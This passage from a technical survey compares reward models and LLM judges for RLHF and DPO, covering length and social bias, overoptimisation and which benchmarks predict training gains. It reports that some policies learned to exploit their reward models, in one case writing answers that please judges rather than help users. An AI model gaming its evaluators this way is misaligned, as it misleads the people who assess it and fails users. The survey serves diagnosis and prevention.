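The first term limits how selective the policy can be. The second reflects the fact that labels carry information only about the answers in the dataset, and the best of $m$ independent draws from a bell curve is only about $\sigma\sqrt{2 \log m}$ above the average. Once $K$ reaches roughly $\log(pM)$, moving the policy further doesn't improve true quality and risks overoptimisation. More data raises the limit very slowly, since doubling the limit requires quadrupling the logarithm of the dataset size. The derivation assumes that the quality of each answer is independent, but real answers resemble one another, so a label on one also carries information about similar ones.

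DPO can also pick up biases from its labels, even though no reward model runs during training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured win rates judged by GPT-4 for DPO and related methods, and found that the 2022 formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning fitted them well. Smaller models, and models held closer to their starting point, relied more on simple features such as length.

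### Length as a driver of reward

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the rise in reward during training comes from length alone. They used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter Llama policies on three tasks: answering general questions (WebGPT), answering technical questions (Stack) and conversation (RLCD). They then sorted answers into groups of similar length and compared rewards before and after training within each group.

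| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before PPO, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate against the starting policy, ordinary PPO | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, PPO rewarded only for length | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate, longest of 8 answers without training | 48% | 57% | 52% |

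On WebGPT, nearly all of the rise in reward came from longer answers. The effect may have been smaller on Stack because answers there were already close to the length limit.

In the length-only runs, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that gave the highest reward to answers of a fixed target length. The resulting policies did about as well as those trained with real reward models. Language models simulating human preferences decided the win rates, and they may favour length themselves. That bias cannot fully explain the result, because picking the longest of eight answers gave longer answers than length-only training on WebGPT and RLCD, but lower win rates. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for moving away from the starting policy ruled out repetitive padding, so the policy had to become more descriptive to reach the target, which would make length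 partly a stand-in for something useful.

### Social bias

A high RewardBench rank is weak evidence that a reward model does not favour stereotypes. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, compared the RewardBench scores of 24 models with their results on tests of safety, ethics and social bias. Models with higher scores tended to be better at recognising safe and morally acceptable answers, with a rank correlation of 0.80 for the average of three tests.

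In the stereotype test, each item gave a short context with a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical continuation. Reward models with higher benchmark scores more often preferred the anti-stereotypical continuation for race (correlation 0.56) and religion (0.52), but not for gender (−0.37, not significant). The family of the underlying language model explained the race and religion results better than benchmark rank did, and the link with rank disappeared when Ghazaryan and Dönmez compared models within a family.

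An average over all stereotypes can hide biases that point in opposite directions. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter classifier preferred the stereotype in 51% of all pairs, which looks neutral. The log-odds for each category imply that it did so in 64% of gender pairs and 58% of occupation pairs, but in 43% of race pairs and 40% of religion pairs (there were only 78 religion pairs). ArmoRM showed no overall preference between male and female pronouns in one test, yet it had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes of the five models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez examined closely.

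A labeller that avoids stereotypes can also favour irrelevant text. InternLM2-7B, one of the better labellers in the Berkeley experiment, avoided stereotypes the most of the five models, but it preferred an irrelevant sentence to a coherent stereotypical one in 56% of pairs. When the prompt explicitly asked for a continuation, it chose the coherent sentence in most pairs, as the other four did, so this preference depends on the prompt's wording.

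Ghazaryan and Dönmez did not train any policies. How much of a social bias a policy inherits from its labels depends on how often the labelled answers differ in ways relevant to that bias. Ordinary prompts about cooking or code may give a policy little chance to learn it.

### Reward models that looked alike before training

Systematic errors in a reward model can remain hidden until a policy learns to exploit them during training. Wen and colleagues found this in pairs of reward models with similar accuracy. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* reports three reward models that did about equally well in best-of-N. The two that soon damaged the policy under PPO had higher RewardBench scores (75.9% and 73.2%) than the one that did not (71.7%).

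All three reward models learned from the same human comparisons, on which raters often disagreed. The model with the highest score learned only the majority's choice, so a split vote counted as much as a unanimous one. The stable model learned from the share of raters who preferred each answer, which gave it smaller score gaps. The smaller gaps may have left the policy less to exploit, but the second unstable model also learned from these shares, so learning from shares can't be the full explanation.

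The example also does not show that high scores are harmful. The paper's own method adds rough labels for whether each answer is good, middling or poor. Reward models trained this way scored between 78.4% and 82.1% on RewardBench and remained stable under PPO.

### Reasoning judges and a gold judge

A generative judge can rate an answer immediately or reason about it first. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reasoning makes a judge safer to train against. The researchers used the open model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and trained small Qwen3 judges to imitate its ratings from 0 to 9. They then used each small judge as the reward model to train several policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO, and scored the results with the gold judge.

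The table shows each judge's agreement with the gold judge on existing answers, beside the outcome of training. An agreement score of 100 is perfect and 0 is chance.

| Judge | Agreement | Policies' scores from the gold judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with written criteria | 89.7 | rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning learned without the gold judge's examples | 86.0 | rose, then fell |
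| 4B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 85.9 | high at the end |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 89.3 | high at the end |

A judge's agreement with the gold judge did not predict how well its policies scored. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge less than either 14-billion-parameter judge did, but its policies ended with much higher gold scores. The judge with the highest agreement in the table led to overoptimisation. Larger judges without reasoning raised the peak gold score and delayed the decline, but did not prevent it. Judges trained on shorter reasoning from the gold judge generally produced weaker policies.

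However, the high gold scores were misleading. Liu and colleagues read the answers of one of the most successful policies and found that it had learned to produce answers that judges score highly instead of answers that help users. The same policy won about 90% of creative writing comparisons on Arena-Hard, where the judge was GPT-4.1, so even a judge that wasn't used in training overrated its answers. The reasoning judges may have learned the gold judge's weaknesses along with its reasoning. If so, a policy that exploits those weaknesses scores well with both.

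This weakens any experiment where a language model both guides the labels and grades the outcome, or where the grader shares the labeller's biases. A drop in the gold score shows overoptimisation, but a rise does not rule it out. Human readers are a useful check, as they were here.

### Labels from inside the judge

A judge may give a wrong verdict even though its internal calculations contain the information for a better one. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) trained a probe, a very small classifier, to predict human preferences from the numbers a judge computes as it reads two answers. They left the judge unchanged.

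The gap between judges' verdicts and probes was widest on the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the worse answer looks better on the surface. Averaged over both answer orders, the verdicts of 50 judges agreed with human labels 45.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Probes on the same judges agreed with the labels 84.6% of the time, or 68.6% after Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of length and other surface features.

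To predict where probes would help, they measured how well length alone predicts the human labels in each benchmark. A higher figure means stronger confounding, since a judge can then appear right or wrong because of length.

| Benchmark | Accuracy from length alone | Probe's gain over the verdict, in points |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96% | 22 |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 80% | 28 |
| RewardBench, easy items | 77% | 18 |
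| MT-Bench | 62% | 11 |
| Chatbot Arena | 59% | 6 |
| JudgeBench | 52% | 2 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 51% | 6 |
| HH-RLHF | 49% | 1 |

The probe's gains over the raw verdict shrank as length confounding fell, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Averaging over both answer orders, which needs no probe, beat the probe on JudgeBench and HH-RLHF and removed much of the difference on most of the other benchmarks.

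Mukherjee and Sitaram then tested whether a probe gives better training labels. They ran DPO on the same pairs with three sets of labels: the judge's verdicts, the probe's predictions and the gold labels. They measured each trained policy's accuracy on held-out pairs with gold labels.

| Pairs | Judge | Policy | Verdict labels | Probe labels | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 7B | 1.5B | 46.3% | 78.7% | 82.5% |
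| LLMBar | 7B | 3B | 62.5% | 77.5% | 86.3% |
| RewardBench 2 | 7B | 1.5B | 90.6% | 93.1% | 96.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 9B | 1.5B | 94.0% | 95.1% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench 2 | 7B | 3B | 92.3% | 93.4% | 96.3% |

Probe labels did much better on LLMBar. They did slightly better on RewardBench 2, but a repeat of that comparison showed no gain. Their advantage on RewardBench 2 grew to 2.9 points when only 256 or 512 pairs were available.

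The DPO results cover only two sets of pairs and do not confirm that the benefit falls as length confounding rises. The more confounded set, RewardBench 2, gained less, but verdict labels already worked well there, which left little to improve.

The large gain on LLMBar may also come partly from length. The shorter answer is the better one in about 80% of that benchmark's pairs. The probe could learn to prefer shorter answers from its human labels, and the policy could learn the same preference from the probe. The held-out pairs follow the same pattern, so this preference would raise the policy's score on them.

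### Correcting for length and style

Developers can try to remove a bias from the reward model, the training or the final evaluation. Singhal and colleagues tried the first two. They balanced the preference data by length, so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, and separately added artificial pairs. The table gives each reward model's accuracy, followed by the correlation of its scores with length.

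| Training data for the reward model | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70.0%, 0.55 | 80.0%, 0.67 |
| Balanced by length | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| Artificial pairs added | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80.0%, 0.43 |

Balancing removed the correlation with length on two datasets but lowered accuracy by 7 to 9 points on all three. Artificial pairs weakened the correlation without lowering accuracy, so reducing length bias doesn't have to make a reward model worse at ranking.

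Changes to PPO itself also helped in some cases. On WebGPT, rescaling the rewards with a running average cut the average answer from 230 tokens to 128, and the policy still won 49% of comparisons with the ordinary PPO policy. On RLCD, the same change shortened answers only from 94 tokens to 82, and the policy won 41% of comparisons. Penalising length directly often stopped the reward from rising. For DPO-type training, the 2024 scaling study found that a length correction changed the trade-off between win rate and distance from the starting policy but did not prevent overoptimisation, and may have made it worse.

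Mukherjee and Sitaram prompted six judges to ignore length and position, which raised their average accuracy on four benchmarks from 56.8% to 61.7%. A probe trained on 256 human labels reached 68.2%. When they also removed the direction that encodes length from the judges' internal states, the bias towards long answers disappeared but agreement with human labels did not change, so removing a bias does not necessarily make a judge more accurate.

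Style control corrects the evaluation, not the labels. In the Berkeley experiment, most of the best labellers' gains remained after style control. It works less well when a policy has learned to get high scores from the judge in ways other than style. Liu and colleagues trained one policy with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers. On Arena-Hard, the policy won more than 95% of comparisons without style control. With style control, it still scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, about level with OpenAI's much stronger o3.

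## Which tests predict training gains better

Accuracy predicts training gains better when the test resembles the training, with similar prompts, similar answers and the same standard of quality. The evidence comes from small experiments with six to nine reward models each, so it supports the general idea better than any particular benchmark.

### Accuracy on human votes

After training nine policies on different labels, Frick and colleagues checked which measurements of the labellers would have predicted the results. One part of PPE contains 16,038 votes by Chatbot Arena visitors, each between answers from two of 20 leading chat models. Frick and colleagues measured how often each reward model preferred the answer the visitor chose, leaving out ties. They also ranked the 20 chat models by how often each reward model preferred their answers, and compared this ranking with the one from the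 visitors' votes.

Accuracy on individual votes was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.77. Agreement on the ranking of whole chat models predicted almost nothing.

| Labeller | Votes predicted correctly | Agreement on the ranking of chat models | Accuracy when visitors preferred the shorter answer | Policy's gain in Arena score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 55.8% | +38 |
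| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 54.0% | +31 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 0.76 | 45.8% | +26 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 54.0% | +22 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 0.89 | 56.8% | +11 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 54.7% | −2 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 54.5% | −5 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 0.76 | 52.4% | −5 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 0.86 | 62.7% | −6 |

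Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model was the best at ranking the chat models but the worst at predicting individual votes. This is possible because each chat model appears in about 1,600 comparisons, so even a slight preference for better answers is enough to produce a good ranking. A reward model can also rank chat models well by recognising their typical styles, but that doesn't help it label answers that all come from one policy.

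The correlation rose to 0.80 when Frick and colleagues judged each reward model by its weakest type of prompt instead of its average. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area. Accuracy on questions with checkable answers predicted the results less well than accuracy on votes. Mathematics was the most useful of the five subjects. When they replaced the policies' Arena scores with style-controlled ones, the correlations for votes fell slightly and those for checkable answers did not change.

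These correlations are very uncertain because they come from only nine reward models. A correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.22 to 0.95, so the data can't distinguish 0.77 from 0.80. Frick and colleagues also compared many measurements, with 49 combinations of metric and prompt type for the votes and at least 25 for the checkable questions. If 74 measurements were independent of each other and unrelated to training gains, at least one would still reach 0.77 about 40% of the time. The real risk of a chance finding is lower because the measurements overlap heavily and accuracy was an obvious candidate from the start.

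The accuracies and gains in the table have a correlation of 0.71, but this drops to 0.28 without the two Athene models. Athene's possible home advantage applies here too, since PPE's votes also come from Chatbot Arena. PPE may therefore be a good test for developers who want to please Chatbot Arena's visitors, but a weaker one for others.

A preference for long answers also raises accuracy on votes. NaiveVerbosityModel, a dummy model that favours longer answers, predicted 59.8% of the votes, more than Nemotron, OffsetBias or the larger Skywork model did. It was right on only 6% of the votes in which visitors preferred the shorter answer.

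### Accuracy on hard reasoning

*Libra* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for a narrower purpose, training models to solve difficult mathematics problems. Libra Bench has 3,740 answers, written by five reasoning models, to 204 problems from the hardest level of MATH and the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American school competition. The reward model has to decide whether each answer is right or wrong without seeing the solution. Half the answers are correct, so guessing scores 50%.

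Scores on Libra Bench differ greatly from those on RewardBench. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter classifier scores 94.3 on RewardBench but 55.1 on Libra Bench. Libra-RM-32B-MATH, a generative judge that Zhou and colleagues trained to reason before giving a verdict, scores 89.1 on RewardBench and 81.7 on Libra Bench.

To test whether the difference matters, they had seven labellers, including these two, mark four answers per problem as right or wrong. They paired answers marked right with answers marked wrong, and trained two policies on each labeller's pairs with DPO. For both policies, AIME scores rose with the labeller's accuracy on Libra Bench. The best results came from Libra-RM-32B-MATH:

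| Policy | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | AIME 2024 | 55.5% | 57.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | AIME 2025 | 39.2% | 43.3% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | AIME 2025 | 30.7% | 35.4% |

Accuracy matters so much here because it strongly affects how many of a labeller's pairs are right. Suppose half of the answers are correct and the labeller judges each answer correctly with probability $a$. Then a share $a^2$ of its pairs has a correct chosen answer and an incorrect rejected one, and a share $(1-a)^2$ has them reversed. In the remaining pairs, both answers are correct or both are incorrect. At 55% accuracy, 30% of the pairs are right and 20% are reversed. At 82%, 67% are right and 3% are reversed.

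Libra Bench was an unusually close match for this training. It includes the same AIME problems that measured the outcome, and one of the two policies wrote a fifth of the benchmark's answers. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well Libra Bench would predict gains in other subjects. The gains are also uncertain, because each AIME score averages 32 attempts at each of 30 problems and has a standard error of up to 1.6 points. The gain of 2.2 points could be due to chance.

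### Weak and strong labellers

The labellers ranged from barely better than guessing to fairly reliable on Libra Bench. Differences that large also affected the results of Malik and colleagues' PPO runs, which levelled off only once the reward model passed a modest score on RewardBench 2.

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared a weak labeller with strong ones in online DPO, where a labeller marks new answers that the policy writes during training. They chose DeBERTa-v3-large, a small model from 2021, as the weak labeller to provoke overoptimisation. The others included Skywork's newer 8-billion-parameter classifier and Beaver-7B, a safety reward model.

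In training for harmlessness, each labeller also scored the policies trained with it against their starting versions. Policies trained with DeBERTa often won more than 90% of these comparisons, but their average accuracy on seven standard tests of knowledge and common sense could fall by more than 10 points. Training with Skywork's classifier generally reduced accuracy less, but for one policy, Qwen3-1.7B, it produced win rates of only 50% to 60%. A developer who relied on these win rates would have picked DeBERTa.

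The damage varied greatly between runs. With DeBERTa as the labeller, the policy Gemma-2B lost an average of 12.4 points, with a standard deviation of 14.1 across random seeds, because some runs collapsed and others did not. Beaver-7B is a more capable labeller, but the same policy still lost an average of 9.6 points with it.

### One ranking, two very different statistics

*Personalized RewardBench* tests whether a reward model can tell which of two good answers suits a particular user. The paper also trains a small Qwen policy using PPO with each of six reward models, then compares the ranking of the resulting policies with the benchmark's ranking of the reward models. The agreement between the two rankings is 0.93 on one statistic and 0.37 on another.

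| Reward model | Place on the benchmark | Place after PPO | Place in best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Skywork-V2-8B | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Skywork-V2-1B | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Skywork-V2-3B | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| InternLM2-20B | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 6 | 2 | 2 |

The lower figure is Spearman's rank correlation, which treats every place equally. With $d$ as the difference between a model's two places and $n$ as the number of models, it is

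$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 22}{6 \times 35} = 0.37$$

The model that the benchmark put last came second after PPO, which alone contributes 16 of the 22.

The higher figure is normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a statistic used to evaluate search engines. It gives the best model after PPO 63 points, the next one 31, and the others 15, 7, 3 and 1. Each model's points are then divided by $\log_2(i+1)$, where $i$ is its place on the benchmark's list, and added up. The benchmark's order gives a total of 87.6 and the perfect order gives 94.6, a ratio of 0.93. The best model is first in both orders and contributes 63 points to each total.

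With six models, a random order averages 0.70 on this statistic, and even a reversed order scores 0.50. Any order that puts the right model first scores at least 0.90, and no other order scores above 0.88. The 0.93 therefore mainly shows that the benchmark ranked the right model first, which a random order would do one time in six. Two earlier personalised benchmarks scored 0.66 and 0.70, about the same as random orders.

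The PPO results are also unstable. The policy trained with InternLM2-20B scored 0.21 on questions about lifestyle but less than 0.01 on the other two subjects, where the starting policy scored at least 0.12. The training had no penalty for moving away from the starting policy, which may have allowed these drops. InternLM2-1.8B ranked only 54% of the benchmark's pairs correctly, yet the policy trained with it scored an average of 0.33, more than twice the starting policy's average.

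*PRMB* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for counselling conversations, had a rank correlation of 0.70 with best-of-16 results, compared with 0.63 for RewardBench 2. This comparison also used a small sample, about nine reward models, so a few swapped places in the ranking would explain the difference. The study measured quality by how closely an answer's wording matched a counsellor's, which is a poor measure of good counselling.

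### Forecasting the effect of a change

Another approach is to predict what a reward model will do to a particular policy. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, do this for a developer who is about to modify or replace a reward model during reinforcement learning. The developer samples about 16 answers per prompt from the current policy and scores them with both the old and the new reward model. For any feature $f$ of an answer, such as its length, the predicted change is

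$$\Delta f \approx \kappa\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{Cov}_x(f,\; r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}})\big]$$

The covariance is over answers to the same prompt, and the constant $\kappa$ reflects how far training moves the policy. If the new reward model raises the scores of longer answers to a prompt more than those of shorter ones, the policy should start to write longer answers.

To test this, Wang and colleagues altered eight copies of a reward model so that each rewarded headings, list markers, closing summaries or lists of resources more or less than the original did. They fixed their forecasts, then used each copy, plus an unaltered one as a control, to train six versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter policy, for a total of 54 runs. They excluded two altered copies that made answer length grow out of control. For the other six, they correctly predicted the direction of all 20 changes for which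 the forecasts agreed across the six policies. With a constant fitted for each feature, the forecasts explained 82% of the variation in formatting and length after 200 steps. With the same constants, the forecasts explained 66% when the researchers replaced the reward model with three ordinary upgrades.

They were less successful at forecasting quality. They used two stronger reward models as the gold reward and predicted how each edit would change the gap between the original reward model's score and the gold reward. The predicted order of the six edits had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the observed order over steps 20 to 30, but −0.77 by steps 160 to 200. The observed order had reversed during training, so a short trial run would have misled a developer just as much. The three ordinary upgrades kept their predicted order to the end.

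The method takes much less compute than a training run, which Wang and colleagues put at hundreds of GPU-hours, and it uses the policy's own answers. However, they tested it on only one small family of policies and only with reinforcement learning. Developers can use it to see which habits a policy will pick up, but they need a trustworthy gold reward to tell whether users will like those habits.

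### Choosing a labeller

A developer can apply these tests in order of effort, using a leaderboard only to rule out clearly weak candidates. The easiest useful test is to check a labeller's choices by hand on pairs of the policy's own answers. With 200 pairs, the estimate of the labeller's accuracy has a margin of error of about 6 points. Comparing two labellers takes fewer judgements if the developer checks only the pairs on which they disagree. Suppose they disagree on 30% of pairs and one is 8 points more accurate. That labeller is right in about 63% of the disagreements, and judging about 110 of them will usually reveal the difference. At three minutes a pair, this takes five and a half hours.

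The person checking should also note whether the better answer in each pair is good, because correct labels can still produce a poor policy. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Augmented Data Enhances Direct Preference Alignment of LLMs*, give an example with three answers whose quality is 9, 1 and 0. A labeller correctly prefers both the 9 and the 1 to the 0. DPO can satisfy both labels with a policy that writes the answer worth 1 most of the time. In reinforcement learning, mistakes in ranking two low-scoring answers matter less, and harm-aware accuracy takes this into account. A hand check can still miss weaknesses that appear only when the policy starts to write different answers, and it reflects the checker's taste.

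The same pairs can give a rough idea of a labeller's weakest category. If 200 pairs are split evenly across five kinds of task, each kind has 40 pairs and a margin of error of about 14 points, so the lowest score may be due to chance. It is better to collect more pairs for the tasks that matter most. Length bias is easier to measure, since it only requires the scores and lengths of several answers to each prompt. A strong link between score and length is a warning sign, but longer answers are sometimes better. In the Berkeley experiment, InternLM2-7B was right on fewer than half of the votes for shorter answers and still trained a good policy, while Nemotron was the most accurate on those votes and gave no gain. This check also misses every bias other than length.

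Best-of-N then tests whether the labeller can find the policy's best answers. With 500 prompts and 16 answers to each, the policy writes 8,000 answers once, and every candidate labeller scores them. If the prompts have checkable solutions, the comparison needs no human judges. In *Personalized RewardBench*, the six reward models ranked the same in best-of-16 as after PPO, except that two neighbours swapped places (a rank correlation of 0.94). The same judge graded both, which helps explain the close match. But in Malik and colleagues' experiments, the reward model that did best in best-of-16 gave almost no gain in PPO. In PPE, best-of-32 scores predicted DPO results less well than accuracy did. Best-of-N also can't show which of the labeller's errors a policy will learn to exploit during training.

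The last step is a small pilot fine-tune for each of the two or three remaining candidates, using the same answers and settings, plus a control trained on random labels. Judging the results can cost more than the training. A developer needs about 540 votes to reliably detect that one policy is better than another if its true win rate is 56%, which is how often the policy trained with the best labeller beat the one trained with the top-ranked labeller in the Berkeley experiment. If the true win rate is 52%, the developer needs about 4,900.

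The judges should be people or a model unrelated to the labeller, and the pilot should include standard benchmarks as well as votes, to catch the kind of collapse that Oh and colleagues found. Since that collapse happened only with some random seeds, each candidate needs at least two runs. A pilot for reinforcement learning has to run about as long as the real training, because the candidates' ranking can reverse after the first 30 steps. Hou and colleagues' results suggest that even a long pilot on a small policy may overstate the benefit for a large one.
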